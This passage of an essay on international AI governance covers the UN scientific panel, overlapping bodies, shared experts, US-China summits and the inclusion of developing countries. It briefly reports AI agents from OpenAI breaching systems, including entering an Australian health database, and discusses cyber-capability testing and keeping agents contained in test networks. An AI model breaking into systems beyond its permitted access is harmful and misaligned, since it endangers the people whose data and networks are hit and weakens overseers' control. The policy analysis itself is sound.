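The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. It therefore suggested that the scientific panel watch for threats and commission research on when stronger measures would be needed. But the General Assembly told the panel to assess existing research and make no recommendations, so nobody at the UN seems to have the job of announcing that stronger measures are needed.

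Research was a fairly small part of the agency described in the report. The agency's possible functions included setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents and coordinating emergency responses. According to the report, a global mechanism might one day include commitments like CERN's to pool resources for AI research, but AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics. This offers some encouragement to governments that want a joint laboratory, but the report doesn't include a plan for one.

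### Overlapping bodies as a loose system

In spring 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Within a year, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex, a collection of overlapping international arrangements with different members and functions and no authority over one another. Climate policy works this way, with a UN treaty, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, development funds, and coalitions of cities and banks.

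Klein and Patrick thought that using several venues for AI would let governments work on science, standards and military uses at the same time, choose members to suit each task, and start with informal agreements when a treaty isn't possible. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also favours expanding the existing network of bodies over consolidating them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith preferred a framework organised around one lead body, because they thought poorly coordinated national policies would conflict.

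A regime complex has drawbacks. Nobody directs the whole, which leads to gaps and duplication, and rivals have more room to found competing bodies. Klein and Patrick cited cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has badly fragmented its governance. China's decision to found WAICO is consistent with that worry.

They also thought the most likely route to a permanent scientific body was to turn the Safety Report, then a one-off project, into a standing institution. Instead, the UN founded its own panel and the Safety Report continued alongside it, which shows how such overlaps build up.

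The main objection to several venues is that each needs the same few experts. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that separate organisations all had to invest in machine learning specialists, who were already in high demand. The problem has grown more serious since, and it is easy to miss because the bodies have different names. For example, AISI staffs most of the Safety Report's secretariat, coordinates the institutes' network for Britain and runs many of the tests that other bodies cite. Bengio chairs one scientific assessment and co-chairs the other.

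A single cut to AISI's British funding could damage the Safety Report, the network and the supply of independent test results at the same time. This weakens one of the best arguments for dispersal. Cihon and colleagues wrote that a dispersed system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, whereas a centralised system fails if its one body does. Governments that want the resilience of several venues would have to pay for a second institute about as capable as AISI, which would help more than another forum.

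Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether the bodies produce conflicting results, coordinate with one another, and fill gaps without being told to. The record in 2026 is mixed. The two scientific assessments define loss of control differently, which is a small conflict. They coordinate mostly through the people they share. The largest gap is incident investigation, which no international body has taken on.

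Because a joint laboratory on CERN's model would be expensive, Klein and Patrick sensibly advised governments to first assess the research already under way and find out what a joint institution could add. The UN panel could write such a survey under its present mandate at very little cost.

### The United States and China in one venue

A venue for frontier safety research would ideally include the two countries that build most frontier models. Several international bodies include both, but what they require of their members differs widely.

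| Venue | United States | China | What members must hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Two experts, but the government opposes it | Two experts, with the government's support | Nothing |
| Safety Report, 2026 edition | No nominee | Nominee | Nothing |
| Institutes' network | Member | Not a member | Nothing, though some members share models in pairs |
| GPAI | Member | Not a member | Dues |
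| WHO's cancer agency | Member | Member | Dues of about €1.68 million a year |
| ITER fusion project | Member | Member | Money and components |

The two governments evidently can share an institution, and even pay for it, when the subject has little military value. None of these bodies requires either government to show the other a technology it considers vital to its security. A test like Zero Energy would, because its result shows how well a country's best model can break into networks.

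Direct talks have made some progress. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They met again in Washington in September, also without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

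The White House and China's State Council issued nearly identical statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur by November, while the State Council called it an AI dialogue that would meet in November. The difference in names is harmless, but neither statement defined what counts as an incident.

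Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make the US-China relationship more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). This is plausible, since officials who already know each other can react faster in an emergency.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI, though neither government seems to have explained what these would be. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary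 Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

Bessent's other remarks show why joint testing remains unlikely. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

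The incident channel could still be useful, but only if governments learn of incidents to report through it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, the US government could have warned China only after learning of the attack from OpenAI, and even the real breach fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents. It also excludes other countries. Australia, whose health database an OpenAI agent entered in June, would not have heard about it through a US-China channel.

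The two countries could go a little further without exchanging models. Each could test its own companies' systems by a common method and send the other a summary, much as governments sent fallout readings to the radiation committee. The summaries would be difficult to check, though. American testers can download many of China's best models and repeat the tests, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models, so China would have to take more on trust. It might be easier to start with a common method for keeping agents contained during tests. Each country would benefit if the other's agents stayed inside their test networks, and neither would have to reveal how capable its agents were.

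### Inclusion and capability

Developing countries have a strong case for working through the UN. The High-level Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a GPAI declaration and the statements from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, the most possible because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, while 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but no countries in the Western group.

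Developing countries will live with the effects of AI systems that they had no say in building and have little capacity to study. According to the advisory body, none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country in 2024. The United Nations argues that its panel puts governments on an equal footing by giving them all the same assessment at the same time, before they discuss it at the Dialogue.

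An attacker can run a downloaded model from any country, and a developer can move somewhere with weak rules. The advisory body therefore thought that governance had to cover the whole world to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Poorer states also have good reason to prefer fewer venues, because each extra one requires travel, staff and time that they do not have.

The main arguments for small groups are speed, skill and secrecy. The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that some work may be feasible only among countries that share values, have the relevant abilities or can act faster than a large membership. Testing unreleased models is one example, because 193 governments could not approve a test in time or reliably keep an attack method secret.

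But a small group also chooses which dangers to study. Its members will tend to look for risks to their own banks and power grids, in their own languages, and other governments may suspect that members withhold findings that embarrass their companies. This reduces safety as well as fairness, because a government that distrusts a warning may not act on it.

Some experiments need skills that a wider group of countries can provide. Kenya could not have built Zero Energy, but it wrote fraud tasks for the institutes' joint exercise, and a test in Kiswahili needs people who speak it. Wide membership makes sense for this kind of work, particularly with models that anyone can download, but much less sense for work on an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

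Small groups could also do more for the countries they leave out. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra gave the British government early warning, while a ministry in Ghana had to wait for publication. The institutes could agree to warn every government's cybersecurity agency when a test reveals a comparable danger. A one-page notice giving the model's measured ability, its expected release date and advice on defence would be enough, and it could leave out how the attack worked.
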